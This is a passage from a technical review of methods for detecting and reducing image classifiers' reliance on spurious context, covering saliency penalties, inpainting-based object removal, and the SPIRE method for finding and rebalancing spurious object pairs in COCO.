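Training with noise alone raised core accuracy by 7.21 points, although results varied between runs by almost as much. Adding the saliency penalty brought the gain to 11.84 points with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But the test images have the same kind of noise in much the same places as the training images, so a network could do well by learning to ignore noise around the object while still relying on clean water or grass. Photographs with new backgrounds would be a stricter test.

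### Do better heatmaps mean better predictions?

Penalties of this kind are based on the assumption that a network whose heatmap falls on the right region will perform better on new data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with the same assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, but found little support for it in chest X-rays.

Viviano and colleagues made two tasks in which a misleading cue reversed between training and test. In the first, the networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the healthy training images came from one of two sources. In the second, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the pneumonia images in training were taken from one direction (front to back or back to front). The researchers measured how much each network's gradient map overlapped with the relevant region, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect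 match.

| Training | Heart AUROC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUROC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff penalises differences between the network's activations on the whole image and on a copy scrambled outside the region. On the pneumonia task, it raised the AUROC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, but the heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the correct region. GradMask, a gradient penalty similar to RRR, produced the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than chance.

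In an artificial task where the cue was a small box in a corner, better heatmaps went with better predictions. The X-ray cues differ because source and direction affect the whole image, including the part inside the mask. The masks were also rough, with a circle for the heart task and boxes for pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the reversals extreme. ActDiff also did worse than ordinary training when pneumonia was no longer associated with one direction, scoring 0.60 against 0.76.

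A newer method, CAMAL (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar disconnect in everyday photographs. It adds a penalty equal to the average Grad-CAM value outside the object's mask minus the average inside it. The researchers compared it with guidance from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, using six networks and three image collections (breast ultrasound, pets and flowers). CAMAL's heatmaps overlapped with the object by 34% to 81%, compared with 2% to 13% for the CLIP-guided networks. Its heatmaps also identified influential pixels better. When the researchers deleted pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them, the area under the confidence curve was 39% lower than with CLIP guidance, and when they restored pixels in that order, it was 35.3% higher.

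Despite this, CAMAL was more accurate than CLIP guidance in only nine of the 18 combinations. It beat ordinary training in 16, sometimes by very little, and Hundal and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as modest. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the comparison is a weak test for spurious cues.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested for spurious cues directly. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and used a cue that went with the type of clothing in training but was random in the test. The cue was a coloured square, the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of its total that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images that showed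 only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

The researchers also showed the networks only the clothing or only the cue. Training on the clothing alone produced the clearest move away from the cue when the cue was a square or a strongly matching background. It helped less with the tint, because the cut-out clothing was still tinted. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the random-cue test, so the accuracy gains are best cases. Other strengths might have moved the heatmaps further onto the clothing.

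A heatmap penalty can still change predictions substantially, as Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, demonstrate. They use a map C that gives, for each cell (i, j) of the last convolutional layer, its contribution to the score of the correct class minus its contribution to the score of a rival class k. With a mask H that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the loss for one image is

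ℓ = log Σₖ exp(Σᵢⱼ [−Hᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + (1 − Hᵢⱼ)|Cᵢⱼ|])

Ordinary cross-entropy would have −Cᵢⱼ in every cell, so background that supports the right answer would lower the loss. This loss instead increases with any influence from the background.

They tried this on bird photographs in which every training image showed a waterbird by water or a landbird on land. On images with the backgrounds swapped, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 73.3%, and the background's share of the heatmap fell from 46% to 13%. Training on images with the background masked out reached only 61.7%, although masking had done better in the clothing experiment. One likely reason is that the cells of C add up exactly to the difference between the class scores, so the network can't improve the map without changing the scores, whereas a plain gradient has no such connection. Each cell still draws on a wide area of the photograph, so some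 background may influence the cells marked as object.

The gain was much smaller on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, from 74.8% to 75.8%. On images with their usual backgrounds, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 94.4% for the birds and from 82.9% to 81.9% for ImageNet. Setpal and Liu expected this loss because their method discourages the network from using anything around the object, including helpful context. Editing out a single suspect object would let the network still use the rest of the scene.

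## Removing objects by inpainting: keyboards without monitors and streets without cars

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty and colleagues test a network by removing a single object from a photograph. A keyboard classifier should still detect the keyboard after the monitor is removed, but not after the keyboard itself is removed. The test uses only the network's outputs, so it works on any model. The team applied it to a classifier and to segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel, and then trained both kinds of network on the edited photographs.

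### How the removal works

The edit blanks out the object in a photograph x, using its mask m (1 on the object, 0 elsewhere), and an inpainting network G fills the hole:

y = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ G((1 − m) ⊙ x)

Pixels outside the mask keep their original values.

In *Adversarial Scene Editing*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2018) trained the inpainter to restore patches that they had blanked out of ordinary photographs, while a second network tried to pick out the filled-in pixels. Some patches had the outlines of objects from other photographs, which gave the inpainter practice with irregular holes without teaching it to redraw the missing object. Its training didn't involve the models that the researchers later tested, so it couldn't learn to fool them.

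An exact outline is a poor mask because it leaves a silhouette. With COCO's own outlines, a separate classifier no longer detected the object in 66% of the edited images. Outlines from a segmentation program did about as well (68%), and widening them raised the figure to 75%. Three human judges also looked at each of 100 images edited to remove a person, and a removal counted as a success only if none of them could see a person. The success rate was 30% with the tight outlines and 73% with the wider ones. Shetty and colleagues therefore widened the masks slightly for their tests of context.

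They also did not remove any object covering more than 30% of the image, because the inpainter would have had to generate most of the scene. In a test with random rectangles, the structural similarity between the filled image and the original was 0.97 when the holes covered less than 10% of the image, 0.87 at 20% to 30%, and 0.72 at 50% to 60%. Part of this drop occurs simply because a bigger hole leaves fewer original pixels.

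### The consistency condition

Let S_c(I) be the classifier's score for object c in image I, and let I − c be the same image without c. Shetty and colleagues require that

S_c(I − c′) ≥ S_c(I − c) for every other removable object c′

An image that still contains the keyboard should score at least as high for "keyboard" as one that doesn't, whatever else has been removed. In one example, the classifier gave "keyboard" a score of 1.99 when the monitors were removed and 4.67 when the keyboard was removed.

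The worst-case violation rate, V^min, is the share of images containing c in which at least one removal breaks the condition:

min over c′ of S_c(I − c′) < S_c(I − c)

A milder version, V^mean, replaces the minimum with the average over all the other objects. The worst-case rate tends to be higher for objects that appear in cluttered scenes, because each extra object is another chance for the classifier to fail.

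The classifier was VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, trained on about 39,000 COCO photographs. It violated the condition in 34% of cases by the worst-case measure and 24% by the milder one, averaged over the 80 classes. The computer mouse was the most extreme class, with violations in about 95% of its images despite an AP of 0.88. The keyboard, sink and tennis racket also had an AP above 0.8 and violations in more than half their images. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had a high AP and few violations. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a classifier relies on context when an object that is small or hard to recognize usually appears near one that is easy to recognize, as a mouse does near a monitor.

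A violation concerns the order of two scores, so it doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The scores are raw outputs, and a score below zero means a predicted probability under 50%. In one photograph, the fork score was −2.12 with a neighbouring object removed and −1.22 with the fork itself removed. That breaks the condition, but the network would report no fork in either picture. The condition also can't detect a negative pattern. If a cat lowers the score for a tie, removing the cat raises that score and makes the condition easier to satisfy.

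Traces of the removed object may inflate the rate somewhat. By itself, a faint mouse-shaped outline would rarely score higher than an intact mouse, but it could if the classifier depends mildly on the monitor.

### Training the classifier on edited photographs

Shetty and colleagues tried two ways of using the edits in training. In random removal, they picked one object from a photograph uniformly at random, removed it, and deleted its label while keeping the others. The classifier then trained on the original and edited photographs with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

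The other method adds a penalty for breaking the consistency condition, known as a hinge loss:

L_h(I) = Σ_c max[0, S_c(I − c) − min over c′ ≠ c of S_c(I − c′)]

The penalty is zero when the scores are in the right order and otherwise equals the difference between them. In the keyboard example it would be 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68, if no other removal lowered the keyboard's score further. This method needs an edited copy for every removable object in the photograph, so it takes more work than random removal.

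Shetty and colleagues tested the results on edited photographs and on two kinds of unedited ones. The first kind, "single" images, are COCO photographs that show only one labelled object. The second kind comes from UnRel, a dataset introduced in *Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* (Peyre, Laptev and colleagues, 2017) for testing programs that search for relations between objects. Peyre and colleagues searched the web with 76 unusual queries such as "person ride giraffe", collected more than 1,000 images and drew boxes around the objects named in each query. Shetty and colleagues used 1,071 of these images and the 29 classes that match COCO's.

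| Training photographs | Method | Worst-case violations | Average-case violations | mAP, all COCO test images | mAP, Single | mAP, UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (39,000) | Ordinary | 34% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| All (39,000) | Random removal | 32% | 22% | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| All (39,000) | Hinge loss | 25% | 14% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Two or more objects (30,000) | Ordinary | 34% | 24% | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
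| Two or more objects (30,000) | Random removal | 31% | 21% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Two or more objects (30,000) | Hinge loss | 27% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The hinge loss cut violations most, as expected, because it penalises exactly what the violation rate counts. The rate fell from 95% to 36% for the mouse and from 58% to 28% for the keyboard. However, random removal did better on unedited photographs when the classifier trained on the full set, although it had barely changed the violation rate. A lower violation rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier will improve on real scenes. The table gives one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

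The lower half of the table shows a harder test, because those classifiers never saw an object by itself in an unedited training photograph. The two augmentations each recovered half of the drop in performance on Single images. On UnRel, the hinge loss raised mAP to 0.51, slightly higher than the mAP from ordinary training on all 39,000 photographs.

UnRel tests missing context only loosely. A person riding a dog is an odd sight, but people and dogs often appear together in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that uses one to find the other may still do well. The boxes also cover only the objects named in the queries, which means that correctly finding another object may count as an error. This affects all the models, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the scores themselves.

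### Roads and sidewalks

For segmentation, Shetty and colleagues used ADE20k, a collection of scene images in which each region is labeled with a category. Their network, UperNet, distinguishes 140 categories. They removed objects belonging to 90 of these and excluded backgrounds such as road and sky, which are usually too large to inpaint.

They measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. For each pair of categories, they counted how often removing one changed the IoU of the other by more than a set threshold.

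Removing the cars changed the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one street scene, the network predicted a nonexistent sidewalk after the car was removed. Some of the other dependencies were reasonable. Removing the plant from a pot changed the segmentation of the pot half the time, often because the network relabelled it as a bin, which an empty pot resembles. Most changes were for the worse, but the count also includes improvements. Removing an armchair, for example, improved the segmentation of nearby chairs and sofas.

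More accurate networks had the same problem. Shetty and colleagues tested four other designs with mean IoU (mIoU, the average over categories) from 0.324 to 0.420. Removing cars disturbed the segmentation of the sidewalk in 18% to 22% of cases, and the rate was highest for the most accurate of the four. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, finds that newer models still do worse on objects that appear in unusual combinations.

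Removing objects chosen uniformly at random had worked for the classifier, but training the segmentation network on scenes edited this way lowered mIoU from 0.377 to 0.320. Shetty and colleagues attribute the drop to large objects such as beds and sofas, which the inpainter replaces badly. They then tried favouring small objects for removal, and also favouring categories that the network already segments well, so that training concentrates on the difficult ones. Inside the filled hole, they either ignored the network's predictions or penalised it for still predicting the removed object.

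| Objects removed in training | Filled hole | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.377 |
| Random | ignored | 0.320 |
| Mostly small | ignored | 0.379 |
| Mostly easy categories | ignored | 0.375 |
| Mostly small | penalised | 0.377 |
| Mostly easy categories | penalised | 0.385 |

The inpainting itself added little to the training. With small objects, the mIoU was 0.375 when the holes were left unfilled and 0.379 when they were filled. Keeping the objects in the picture and ignoring their labels gave 0.354.

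The last network in the table was also less sensitive to cars. Removing them now disturbed its segmentation of the road in 9% of cases and of the sidewalk in 14%. More importantly, the network did better on unedited street photographs. The next table gives its IoU on 258 photographs with cars and 149 without.

| Network | Road, with cars | Road, no cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, no cars |
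|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Trained with removals | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Sidewalk IoU rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on scenes without cars and fell by 0.02 on scenes with cars. Other differences between the two sets of photographs may explain part of the remaining 0.19 gap, as with the racket's recall gap.

A smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks showed larger improvements, but its results are less trustworthy. When the training scenes all contained at least two of the three, training with object removals raised mIoU on scenes with only one of them from 0.520 to 0.646. But on the full test set, the network trained with removals on these 3,300 scenes scored 0.82, while one trained with removals on all 5,000 scored 0.742, and nothing in the method explains why less data should help so much.

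### Could the inpainting cause the errors?

Inpainting a car out of a street image adds an artificial patch, and the patch might be what causes the network's errors. Shetty and colleagues reply that the effects are sparse. Each category is sensitive to the removal of a few particular objects and hardly affected by the removal of others. If the inpainting itself caused the errors, every removal would have an effect.

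This rules out a general sensitivity to edited pixels, but artifacts can also depend on which object is removed. Cars are fairly large and stand where the road meets the sidewalk. To remove one, the inpainter has to generate that boundary, and a mistake there would affect the road and the sidewalk but not the sky or the buildings. Silhouettes and shadows also differ between objects. Such artifacts would produce a sparse pattern too.

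To check whether the size or shape of the inpainted patch caused the errors, Shetty and colleagues flipped the car's mask from left to right and inpainted that region instead, leaving the car in place. The network's output hardly changed, so the patch's size and shape don't explain the errors. But the flipped patch may have covered an easier part of the scene, and the researchers show the comparison for only two scenes, one with a car and one with a sign. A count over the whole test set would be much stronger evidence.

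The unedited photographs are better evidence that the network depends on cars. It segments sidewalks poorly in real streets without cars, where inpainting cannot be the cause, and training on images with objects removed improves its results on those streets. The dependence is probably real, although artifacts may account for some of the 21% and 22%.

Later studies check their edits more thoroughly. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects from 307 scenes to compare how people and AI models describe them. They too widened the masks and excluded those above 30% of the image. Two people checked each removal, and the researchers repeated the experiment with a different type of inpainter and measured changes outside the mask. Their main findings held. For driving scenes, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action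 Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) had annotators rate three removal methods, including on whether they removed the object's visual effects on its surroundings. *What Do They See?* (2026) relies more on realism, arguing that photorealistic filling lets researchers attribute a changed output to the missing object. Realism helps, but a realistic fill can still get details of the scene wrong, such as the position of the kerb.

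### Choosing removals without looking at the training data

Random removal treats every object in a photograph alike. If a picture contains a racket, a person, a bench and a ball, only one edit in four removes the person, and none does if the person fills more than 30% of the frame. The original photographs also stay in the training set, and nearly all the rackets in them appear with people. Plumb and colleagues calculate that the method, which they call QCEC after the paper's subtitle, can leave two objects correlated after the edits.

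Removing objects also can't supply every kind of missing example. A classifier that treats cats as evidence against ties needs more images that contain both, and removal can't create those.

A classifier may also learn to use the inpainted patches as a cue, as it can with grey boxes, because each patch appears where an object's label was deleted. For example, it could learn that a smudge beside a keyboard means there is no mouse. That would lower its violation rate on edited photographs without making it better at recognising a mouse.

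## SPIRE: finding spurious objects by hiding them

The violation rate that Shetty and colleagues used measures how much a classifier depends on an object's surroundings in general. SPIRE tests one named object at a time. For a main object M and a possible spurious object S, Plumb and colleagues take the training images that contain both, hide S, and count how often the classifier changes its answer about M:

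R(M, S) = P[f_M(x − S) ≠ f_M(x) | x contains M and S]

Here x − S is the image with S hidden, and f_M is the classifier's yes-or-no prediction for M. For rackets and people, R is 63%.

To hide the people, Plumb and colleagues fill the rectangle around each one with plain grey, except where it would cover the racket. A rectangle avoids the person-shaped silhouette that a tight outline can leave. But it also hides part of the court, and perhaps a ball or some of the net, so R, which is meant to measure the effect of hiding the person, also includes the effect of hiding these.

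R counts changes from yes to no and from no to yes. If the classifier finds about 87% of the rackets in these images, as it does in the test photographs, then at most 13 answers in 100 can change from no to yes. At least 50 of the 63 changes must therefore be rackets that the classifier no longer finds. After the edit, it would find between 24% and 50% of the rackets, which fits the 41.2% it finds in real photographs without people.

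With heatmaps, a developer has to guess what each image's map means and then decide whether the guesses form a pattern. The user studies of saliency maps give little reason to trust that process. R measures the pattern across images, and a program can compute it for every pair of annotated objects and sort the results, so nobody has to suspect in advance that people are the spurious object.

An earlier method also compared pairs of objects, but it needed real photographs of each object without the other. COCO has only 34 photographs of rackets without people, but SPIRE creates many more by hiding the people in photographs that show both.

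### A racket photograph with a misleading heatmap

Plumb and colleagues describe a tennis photograph whose gradient map suggests that the classifier isn't relying on the player. But when they hid the player, the classifier no longer found the racket, and when they hid only the racket, it still reported one.

Only the first result points to the player. The second shows that something other than the racket is enough for a yes, and that could be the court. The player's influence may not have appeared in the map because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and hiding a person is a far larger change. This is one photograph, chosen as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often gradient maps mislead people in this way.

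### The search of COCO

COCO's 80 categories give 6,320 combinations of a main object and a spurious one. Plumb and colleagues tested the about 2,700 pairs that appear together in at least 25 training images, and found 29 with an R of at least 40%. Some borderline pairs may be on the list by luck, because with 25 images, a pair whose true R is 30% has nearly a one-in-five chance of reaching 40%.

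For each pattern, they also report how far the two objects are from being independent in the data:

bias = [P(S | M) − P(S)] / P(S)

A bias of 0 means that the spurious object is as common in images of the main object as in the whole collection. A bias of 1 means it is twice as common, and a bias of −1 means the two never appear together. One version of the paper prints the formula without the division, but it reports a bias of 6.56, and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the values fit only the divided form.

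| Main object | Spurious object | Share of all images with the spurious object | Share of main-object images with it | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | cat | 4% | 1% | −0.66 |
| Toothbrush | person | 54% | 54% | −0.01 |
| Tennis racket | person | 54% | 99% | 0.83 |
| Dog | sheep | 1% | 3% | 1.05 |
| Fork | dining table | 10% | 76% | 6.56 |

The shares are rounded, so they don't reproduce every bias exactly. The largest possible bias depends on how common the spurious object is. People appear in 54% of images, so the bias for a person can't exceed 1/0.54 − 1 = 0.85, and the racket's bias is almost at that limit. For a dining table the limit is about 9.

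Anyone would expect forks to be paired with dining tables, since most forks in COCO lie on or near a table. The pairing of dogs and sheep is less obvious. Sheep are about twice as common in dog photographs as elsewhere, but roughly 97% of dog photographs contain no sheep, so a developer looking through examples would seldom see the two together.

Tie and cat is a negative pattern, a type that earlier methods had not found. The sign comes from the bias and from the accuracy gaps on real photographs. R doesn't show it, because R counts a change the same way whether hiding the cat makes the classifier find the tie or lose it.

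The toothbrush has a bias of almost zero, so searching the labels for objects that appear together would miss it. Another of the 29 pairs, bird and sheep, has a bias of 0.00.

### Could the grey box cause the change?

A grey rectangle might change a model's answer simply because it is unfamiliar, like the black patches that Salient ImageNet avoids. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found a strong effect of this kind when they blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions soon changed, even when the least important squares were removed first, and shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph.

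A vision transformer did much better. It processes an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them, and its predictions mostly stayed the same. A convolutional network such as SPIRE's ResNet18 needs a complete rectangular image, so patches can't be left out. Training the ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out also reduced the problem.

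Jain's team used a harsher test than SPIRE's. Its scattered black squares look something like a crossword, and an ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 classes, so a higher score for "crossword puzzle" can replace the right answer. SPIRE covers each hidden object with one box, and its classifier gives a separate yes or no for each category.

Plumb and colleagues tested whether the grey boxes themselves were changing predictions by looking at R for object pairs in general. Hiding an object changed the prediction 10.0% of the time on average (median 7.7%). These figures should be much higher if grey boxes alone were enough to change the prediction. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people often fill much of the frame, and a small box over a cup is a poor control for a large one over a tennis player.

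More recent networks are also sensitive to grey. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) covered everything around an object in a COCO photograph with grey, then used the object's features to search for others of the same category. Ten networks kept between 28% and 67% of their usual success rate. When a search failed because of the edit, the object's features had typically become slightly more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category, so the networks apparently treat grey as a kind of background.

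This edit removes the whole scene, so it should cause larger losses than hiding a single companion object. The smallest third of the objects kept 20% of their success rate on average, and the largest third kept 80%. Size may also matter when only a companion is hidden. Toothbrushes, forks and ties are often small, and a box over the person holding or wearing one can hide most of its immediate surroundings. Some of the high R values for these objects may therefore come from losing the surroundings rather than the person specifically.

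Meivar and Avidan also tried black, blurred and shuffled fills. The ranking of the ten networks hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means an identical order). If the same is true of object pairs, which they didn't test, SPIRE's ordering of the pairs is more reliable than the exact percentages or the 40% cut-off. In a separate task, Plumb and colleagues removed airplanes from runway photographs in two ways. Covering them with grey boxes changed 52.6% of the predictions, and inpainting changed 42.6%. The dependence on airplanes therefore appears with both edits, but its measured size varies.

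The best evidence comes from unedited photographs. For the 29 patterns, the recall and hallucination gaps were large and mostly had the same sign as the bias. Grey boxes can't have caused these gaps, since the photographs contained none. Other differences between the photographs could have, but the direction of the gaps would then have to match the hiding test by coincidence in most of the 29 cases.

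### Correlation and reliance

Plumb and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on 13 object pairs, using training sets of 2,000 COCO images. Half the images in each set contained the main object and half contained the spurious one. The share of spurious-object images that also showed the main object, p, ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%. For eight pairs, accuracy on the balanced distribution fell as p approached either extreme. For the other five, accuracy held up even under a strong positive correlation.

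R generally rose more steeply towards the extremes for the eight pairs than for the five. Only the training mix changed, not the objects or the type of edit, so a general sensitivity to grey boxes can't explain the rise.

The five resistant pairs show that a strong correlation between two objects does not always make a classifier rely on one to detect the other. This is probably because some main objects are easy to recognise on their own, so the classifier gains little from using the other object. The labels record how often two objects appear together, but not how hard each is to recognise.

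Correlation isn't necessary for a spurious pattern either, as the toothbrush shows. Plumb and colleagues don't explain this case, but two objects can be correlated within one type of scene and uncorrelated across the whole dataset. Suppose that people appear in 20% of bathroom photographs but in 54% of the bathroom photographs with a toothbrush. Inside a bathroom, a person would then be good evidence for a toothbrush, even though people are no more common in toothbrush photographs than in COCO as a whole. A network could use this by combining the person with the tiles and the sink, but you wouldn't find the pattern by counting object pairs.

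### Removing a cue inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after attempts to remove them inside the network. This is a less serious problem than it may sound for a test that hides a person and checks the classifier's answer, because that test changes the image rather than the network.

They ran each classifier twice, on an image x and on a copy x∖q without the cue q. At one layer l, they took the internal values at the cue's location in the first run and replaced them with the values from the second. They then let the first run continue and measured how much of the cue's effect had gone:

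W_l = [z_c(x) − z_c(after replacement at l)] / [z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q)]

Here z_c is the score of the class the network predicted for the original image. A value of 1 means the replacement had the same effect on the score as removing the cue from the photograph, and 0 means it had no effect.

The test images were birds pasted onto land or water, and cars pasted into scenes with an accompanying object. For 86% to 93% of image-cue combinations, W_l fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers. This typically began about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other locations, so it was too late to remove it by replacing the values at the original location.

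The denominator of W_l is the effect of removing the cue from the photograph itself, so this kind of removal is the study's standard. SPIRE also edits the image before any layer has processed it, so the results aren't evidence against it. They are a reason to doubt tests that blank out the person's location in a late layer, because such a test could show no effect even when the classifier relies on the person.

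SPIRE could still adopt Wang and Lu's criterion, which counts a cue as used if removing it lowers the class score by a set amount, even when the answer stays the same. A drop in the predicted probability of a racket from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't count toward R, because the answer is yes at both values, so R can underestimate how much a confident classifier relies on a cue.

They also included two controls that SPIRE lacks. One replaced the background with another of the same kind, and the other replaced internal values in random regions the same size as the cue. Neither reproduced the results for the real cue. An equivalent control for SPIRE would place a grey box of the same size away from both the person and the racket, although a close-up of a player may leave no room for one.

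### What the search can miss

SPIRE can hide only objects that someone has outlined. COCO has no category for tennis courts, so if a classifier used the court to recognise rackets, that pattern would not appear in the list of pairs. Hiding one object at a time can also miss a cue when another object can replace it. If either a player or a ball is enough for the classifier to predict a racket, hiding the player won't change the prediction while the ball is visible. Plumb and colleagues leave patterns that involve several objects to future work.

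Negative patterns are harder to find because the test needs images with both objects. Only about four COCO images in 10,000 contain both a tie and a cat, and a rarer pair may not reach the minimum of 25. Plumb and colleagues suggest starting from other groups of images. For example, one could paste cats into photographs of ties and count how many ties the classifier misses.

The ranking also doesn't separate spurious patterns from useful context, so the user has to judge which is which. Needing the table to detect a fork might be acceptable in a program that only processes images of restaurant tables, but not in one that sorts cutlery. Plumb and colleagues treated all 29 patterns as spurious and tried to repair them.

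## SPIRE: rebalancing the training set with edited images

Plumb and colleagues repair the racket classifier by changing the mix of training photographs until the presence of people no longer helps it detect rackets. COCO has too few real photographs of rackets without people to simply repeat them, so SPIRE makes new ones by hiding the people, as in its search for patterns. It also adds other edited images so that the edits don't reveal whether a photograph contains a racket.

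### The balanced distribution

The target is a mix of images that Plumb and colleagues call the balanced distribution. The main object stays as common as it was, and the spurious object becomes equally common with and without it:

P(Spurious | Main) = P(Spurious | not Main) = 0.5

About 300 in every 10,000 COCO images show a racket. In the balanced distribution, 150 of these would also show a person and 150 would not, and the 9,700 images without a racket would be split evenly too. The presence of a person would then be no evidence for or against a racket. SPIRE doesn't make rackets more common without people than with them, because that would penalize a network for using people rather than just remove the benefit of doing so.

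Any shared value would make the two objects independent, so independence alone doesn't justify choosing 0.5. The obvious alternative is the spurious object's frequency in the original data. Dining tables appear in 10% of COCO images but in 76% of those with a fork, so there are about three fork images with a table for each one without. Using 10% would leave one fork image with a table for every nine without, and a model's score would depend mostly on forks away from tables. Plumb and colleagues see no reason to assume such a large shift, so they give both kinds of image equal weight. This is a convention for comparing models and doesn't predict how often forks will appear with tables in new photographs.

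The researchers also use the balanced distribution for evaluation. They measure accuracy on unedited photographs from each split and reweight the results to match that distribution, so a model can't score well by recognising edits. In training, they shift the data towards the balanced distribution but don't always balance it fully, because too many edited images could make the model worse on ordinary ones.

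### Why the edits could become a new cue

If a developer added only racket photographs with the people hidden by grey boxes, every image with a grey box would contain a racket, and the network could learn to treat the box as a sign of a racket. It would then get the edited images right without learning to recognise the racket itself, and would still miss rackets in real photographs without people.

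SPIRE's second aim is therefore to make P(Main | Artifact) = 0.5, where an artifact is any trace of editing, such as a grey box or a pasted object. To add an object, SPIRE cuts it out of another photograph along its outline and pastes it in the same position in the new one, where it may look out of place.

For a rare object, the box is still informative at a value of 0.5. If 3% of all images but half of the boxed ones contain a racket, a box makes a racket much more likely. Setting the value to P(Main) would avoid this. Plumb and colleagues prefer 0.5 because it most heavily penalizes a network that relies on the box alone, and they don't measure accuracy on images with boxes anyway.

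### An example with 200 images

In the simplest setting, the main object and the spurious object each appear in half the images. The probability p = P(Main | Spurious) then determines the size of every split. With 200 images and p = 0.9, there are 90 in Both, 10 in Just Main, 10 in Just Spurious and 90 in Neither.

Just Main and Just Spurious each need 80 more images. SPIRE makes them with four edits, keeping the originals:

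- Hiding the spurious object in an image from Both gives a Just Main image.
- Hiding the main object in an image from Both gives a Just Spurious image.
- Pasting the main object into an image from Neither gives a Just Main image.
- Pasting the spurious object into an image from Neither gives a Just Spurious image.

Both and Neither each make up 0.5p of the data, and the small splits 0.5(1 − p) each. The shortfall in each small split is 0.5(2p − 1), and each of the two edits that feed it supplies half of this, or 0.25(2p − 1). Dividing by the size of the source split gives the probability of applying each edit:

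0.25(2p − 1) / 0.5p = (2p − 1) / 2p = 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44

SPIRE achieves both aims. Each edit is applied to 90 images and yields 40 new ones, so the small splits each grow to 10 + 40 + 40 = 90. The main object appears in 40 of the 80 images with a grey box and in 40 of the 80 images with a pasted object.

Shetty and colleagues' random removal, which deletes one object from each photograph, doesn't balance the splits. Edited copies of the 90 images in Both add 45 images to Just Main and 45 to Just Spurious. Edited copies of the 20 images with only one of the two objects contain neither, so they join Neither. The splits then have 90 images in Both, 55 in Just Main, 55 in Just Spurious and 110 in Neither, and the main object is still almost twice as likely to appear when the spurious one is present as when it is absent.

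| Training set | Both | Just Main | Just Spurious | Neither | P(Main \| Spurious) | P(Main \| no Spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, original | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| p = 0.9, SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| p = 0.9, random removal | 90 | 55 | 55 | 110 | 62% | 33% |
| p = 0.1, original | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| p = 0.1, SPIRE | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% |
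| p = 0.1, random removal | 10 | 95 | 95 | 190 | 10% | 33% |

With p = 0.1 the pattern is negative, and Both and Neither are the small splits. SPIRE adds images to Both by pasting the missing object into images from the other two splits, and to Neither by covering the object in those images with a grey box. Each edit is applied with probability 0.4/0.9, which again gives 40 images, so every split reaches 90. The two objects are now independent, but in the edited images the artifacts predict the label perfectly, because every image with a pasted object contains the main object and no image with a grey box does.

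Random removal does worse here. It leaves P(Main | Spurious) almost unchanged, because removing objects can't create images that contain both objects. Only five of its 190 edited images contain the main object. The main object's share of the training set also falls from 50% to 27%, which biases the network toward predicting that the object is absent.

### When the main object is rare

Because most COCO categories are rare, the balanced distribution is a poor target for editing. Keeping a rare object's share constant means that most of the edited images must lack it, so a grey box would predict its absence. A rare spurious object also requires many edited images. Sheep appear in about 1% of COCO images, and putting sheep in half of all the images without dogs would take around 100 edited images for each real one.

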